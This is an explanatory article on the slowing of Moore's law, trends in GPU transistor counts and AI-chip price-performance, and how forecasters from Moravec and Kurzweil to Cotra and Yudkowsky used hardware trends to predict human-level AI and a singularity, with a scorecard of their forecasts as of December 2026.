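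Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds at the old rate and put several processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores help only when programmers can divide the work among them. House's reasoning no longer held, because the number of transistors could still double without each one becoming 26 percent faster.

Transistor counts also began to fall behind around 2010. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company's pace was now closer to two and a half years than two (Fortune, 2015).

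The current pace depends partly on what counts as a chip. Nvidia designs the graphics processing units, or GPUs, that most AI developers use. Its Blackwell GPU combines two dies because each was already about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The manufacturing process also offered little improvement in density over the H100's, according to a Maximum PC article on Readly (2024). Nvidia also builds Blackwell's successor, Rubin, from two dies at the size limit. Rubin debuted on January 5, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

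| GPU | Announced | Dice | Transistors in total | Transistors per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2022 | 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | 2 | 208 billion | 104 billion |
| Rubin | January 2026 | 2 | 336 billion | 168 billion |

From the H100 to Rubin, the total number of transistors per GPU doubled about every 22 months, slightly faster than Moore's two-year rule. The number per die doubled only about every three and a half years. Moore counted the components on a single piece of silicon, so the slower figure is the fairer comparison with his forecast. The dies in GPUs like these have stopped growing, which removes one of the sources of growth he relied on in 1975.

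Some recent claims that the law still holds do not account for this. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) supports its claim with Apple's new record every two years, most recently the 184 billion transistors of the M3 Ultra. But the M2 Ultra of 2023 had 134 billion, so the record rose by 37 percent in about two years. Both chips also consist of two joined dies.

The economic part of Moore's argument may have held up less well. The semiconductor analyst G. Dan Hutcheson defended the law for more than 40 years, but in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) he declared it dead because wafer cost per unit area was rising faster than transistor density. If so, each transistor costs more on a new process than on the previous one, even if every die works.

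Performance has nevertheless kept growing faster than the number of transistors. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell but, by SiliconANGLE's figures, five times the peak speed for running AI models in a 4-bit number format. Much of this kind of progress comes from specialized design. The research organization Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations per second on GPUs grew about 20 percent a year, doubling every 3.8 years. Shorter number formats and circuits built for AI's matrix arithmetic added further gains.

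To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long did not count as an improvement. From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave that rate in November 2026.

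The estimate covers only twelve quarters, and the uncertainty range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then sped up sharply as buyers moved to Blackwell. But the doubling time is also roughly 1.7 years over the longer period between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300, a later Blackwell chip that offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

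These figures reflect business decisions as well as technology. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought more than three times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200. This is partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners close to the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, price-performance would rise without any change to the chips.

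## Forecasts of human-level AI and the singularity from hardware trends

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used the falling price of computing to predict when machines will match human intelligence. The usual argument combines a brain-equivalent estimate (the computation per second needed to match what a human brain does), a price trend and a budget. If price-performance doubles every T years, the number of years until the hardware is affordable is

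T × log₂(brain-equivalent estimate / computation per second that the budget buys today)

Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in either the estimate or the budget adds or removes only 3.3 doublings.

| Size of the error | Shift at 12-month doubling | At 18 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
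| 1 million times | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

This tolerance helps less than it seems to, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by far more than a factor of ten. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) compares figures from about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 floating-point operations per second. The highest assume a simulation of the brain's chemistry, which may be unnecessary for matching what the brain does. At an 18-month doubling time, hardware would take about 57 years to get from the lowest figure to the highest.

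The formula also gives a date only for the hardware. That date applies to AI only if someone has written the right programs by then, and researchers disagreed from the start about whether that would happen.

### Moravec and McCarthy in 1976

As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Hans Moravec programmed a vehicle to steer around obstacles with a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each picture. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) and a less technical version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he blamed much of AI's slow progress on weak computers. He estimated that the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, was about a million times too slow.

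In one calculation, he estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second to a million-point image, while a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation. In the other, he counted 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. That makes 40 trillion bits per second, compared with 8.5 million for the PDP-10.

Moravec's price trend came from transistors, which had become ten times cheaper every five years, or 100 times per decade. He expected a faster fall as microprocessors went into cars and household appliances: 100-fold in five years, then tenfold in the next five. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small computers, each slightly weaker than a PDP-10. Another thousandfold improvement would therefore close the gap in ten years. At the ordinary rate, the same money would have fallen ten times short, which means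 a delay of five years. (In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec remembered the plan as an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, costing a few billion dollars. The 1978 essay has only the million.)

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was not convinced. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, thought that the ideas of the time might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and that 1976 computers could probably reach it with good enough programs.

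McCarthy's best argument was that a slow computer can do the same job as a fast one if given more time. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-like vision on a single picture.

That objection is strong against the claim that researchers already knew the right methods, but weaker against the claim that they needed faster computers, because they also had to find out which methods worked. Moravec often had to run his program for hours to judge a change, and he left promising ideas untested because testing them would have taken days or weeks. McCarthy himself acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase.

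The hardware arrived roughly fifteen years later than forecast. Moravec later gave his 1970s estimate as a trillion operations per second, which was forecast to cost $1 million by about 1988. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a cluster that performed over 10 trillion operations per second for about $6 million, a record low price.

### From the retina to a $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based a new estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, whose function he could compare with computer vision. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS.

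The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume. By his own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. He also cited Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but this adds little support because he had no separate measurement of that fraction.

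Moravec expected computers with 100 million MIPS to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. According to his book excerpt *Power and Presence* (1998), personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS, so they needed another 20 doublings. That would take until about 2017 if power doubled every year, 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec believed the doubling time had already shrunk from two years to one.

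He chose $1,000 because he thought a machine had to cost less than a person to be worth using. Supercomputers would come close much sooner, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of people were available. From 1960 to 1990, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers' budgets shrank about as fast as computers became cheaper.

Moravec's forecasts extrapolated price-performance and did not depend on Moore's count of components. The 1978 essay does not list Moore among its references, and the 1998 article never mentions him. The chip was only the latest way to improve price-performance, and the 1998 price curve begins in 1900 with mechanical calculators, almost sixty years before the first chip.

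### From human-level AI to a singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would create still more intelligent successors, and that progress would become too fast to foresee. He called this the singularity and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He cited Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, not Moore, for the hardware trend behind this forecast.

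Vinge was less sure about the hardware than his dates suggest. Most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. But some suspected that single neurons did much more computing than people generally believed, so computers could be ten billion times too weak to match the brain. Vinge thought that if this was true, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and the singularity might never happen. Clock speeds did level off in the mid-2000s, but the cause was heat, and computing kept getting cheaper.

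Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out when such a process would run away. He let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = exp(W). If people add knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(t), which Moravec called "a regular Moore's law". If computers do the work, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

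dW/dt = V, which gives V = −1/t

Speed then rises without limit as t approaches zero from below. When people and computers both contribute (dW/dt = 1 + V), growth looks exponential for a long time but still reaches infinity at a finite date.

Moravec considered V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through more knowledge may take more computation. He found that much weaker assumptions, including V = W², still produce a singularity, while V = W gives only exponential growth. He could not say exactly what happens in between, but for the simplest cases, where V = W^p, calculus shows that speed reaches infinity in a finite time whenever p is greater than 1.

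The result therefore depends on how much each new piece of knowledge speeds up computers, and Moravec had no measurement of that. He had scaled the units to remove all constants, so the equations cannot provide a date. They also leave out factories and experiments, which do not automatically speed up with computers.

Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology grows exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He wrote that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. He counted chips as the fifth technology in computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would probably come next.

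Kurzweil's basic model is Moravec's case V = W, which gives exponential growth. He then added exponentially growing spending, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. (He made a mistake in solving the equations, and his printed answer simplifies to an exponential of t². The curve he fitted to the data does have the form he described.)

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing capacity around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. His forecasts assumed that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, which made the first date about six years earlier.

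Kurzweil considered the hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected much of the software to come from scanning the brain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his best-known forecasts, that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 there will be a singularity in which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold.

At a talk in about 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, asked Kurzweil why the price curve would continue as before for another thirty years if computers matched people in the 2020s and then thought thousands of times faster. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI would keep the curve on track. His model does include computers helping to design computers, but it assumes that human and machine researchers fit on the same smooth curve, and Yudkowsky was questioning that assumption.

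### Biological anchors and the cost of training

Earlier forecasters had mostly estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train one. She circulated her work with a note titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, which warned that the numbers were still in flux. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. A computer with Moravec's 100 million MIPS would need about 30 years to perform that many.

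Cotra used several "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation the training would need. Some were based on the size of the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the AI must learn, from seconds to years. The highest was based on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She put 90 percent of the weight on the anchors and 10 percent on the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

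She then estimated when someone could afford the training from trends in spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. The report put the chance of transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world beyond recognition, at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to the summary in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

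Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He also pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to compare the amount of computation, since brains and AI systems use it so differently. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find methods that needed less computing power and that Cotra's model did not include, so he thought her dates were too late.

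Yudkowsky was less fair to Moravec, whom he presented as having predicted human-level AI for about 2010. *Mind Children* gave dates for hardware, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted in the comments on the essay. It projected a brain-equivalent $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer with the same power by 2030.

Christiano also used computer chess to compare progress in hardware and software. A program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation using modern algorithms, or for less than a thousandth of the cost using modern hardware. By that measure, hardware contributed more. But the old algorithms could hardly reach the 2015 standard of play on any amount of hardware, so by that measure software was more important. This supports Yudkowsky's point that there is no fixed exchange rate between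 knowledge and computing power.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has held up well. Grace converted 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second. At the price she found in 2015, $3 for each billion operations per second, that much power cost about $90,000. If performance per dollar has since doubled every 1.7 years, the long-run rate that Epoch AI found for AI chips, it costs about $1,000 in 2026. (This is a rough extrapolation, and it mixes the prices of chips and complete computers.)

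By the same calculation, Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain is behind schedule. His estimate of that power is nearly 700 times what $1,000 now buys, or about seven times after his 100-fold reduction for brain-like calculations. His curve also implies that price-performance should now double in less than a year.

The budget was Moravec's biggest mistake. Grace calculated that a $1,000 brain lasting three years and working 40 hours a week would cost 16 cents an hour, far less than a human worker. She thought someone would pay about $1 million. Even that was too low for training. At Grace's 2015 prices, GPT-3's 10^23 operations would cost about $3 million. Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years of that growth would raise the cost to roughly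 half a billion dollars, with performance per dollar improving about 50% a year. This estimate from trends is far above the $20 million that Moravec thought nobody would spend.

Moravec had already described why such spending could make sense, though he did not apply this reasoning to his budget. He expected big computers to train programs that manufacturers would then copy into many cheap robots. The training cost is spread across all the copies, much as a chip's design cost is spread across all the chips made from it.

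A larger budget would have moved Moravec's hardware date to the 2000s, well before anyone had human-level AI. By Grace's figures, renting the computing power he equated with a human brain cost $100 an hour in about 2009, less than some people earn. Either he underestimated the computing power needed or software mattered a great deal. This supports McCarthy, but AI later improved enormously as developers used more computation, which supports Moravec.

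Cotra predicted this growth in computation fairly well. Her main error was in algorithmic progress, as Alexander shows with growth rates that John Crox took from Epoch AI's data:

| Growth per year | Expected by Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Computation used for training | 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Both combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

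Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI and said she had spent less time on this trend than on any other part of the model. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones.

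In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, with a median date of 2043. When Crox corrected the model to use the measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound and one number was wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) sides with Yudkowsky and argues that letting models compute for longer while they answer was the sort of new method he had expected. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of the error, and the error came largely from the part he said nobody could graph. But growth in computation drove much of the progress, as Cotra had assumed, so Yudkowsky's claim that such forecasting models are useless looks too strong.

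AI can also now do longer tasks on the scale used in Cotra's anchors. In February 2026 Alexander reported, citing measurements by the evaluation group METR, that models could do tasks that take people hours and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. By the end of the year, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Status in December 2026 |
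|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978: brain-equivalent hardware for $1 million | about 1988 | about 15 years late |
| Moravec's *Mind Children*, 1988: 10 trillion operations per second for $10 million | before 2010 | met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998: 100 million MIPS for $1,000 | 2020s | roughly on time |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | about 2023 | missed |
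| Kurzweil: AI that can do everything humans can | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil: singularity | 2045 | open |
| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI | 50 percent by 2052 | open; growth assumptions too low |

The end of Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 date will be the next deadlines to pass. Cotra's forecast will be harder to judge even after those dates, because she gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031. If it did arrive by then, that would be evidence against her median but would not prove her probabilities wrong.
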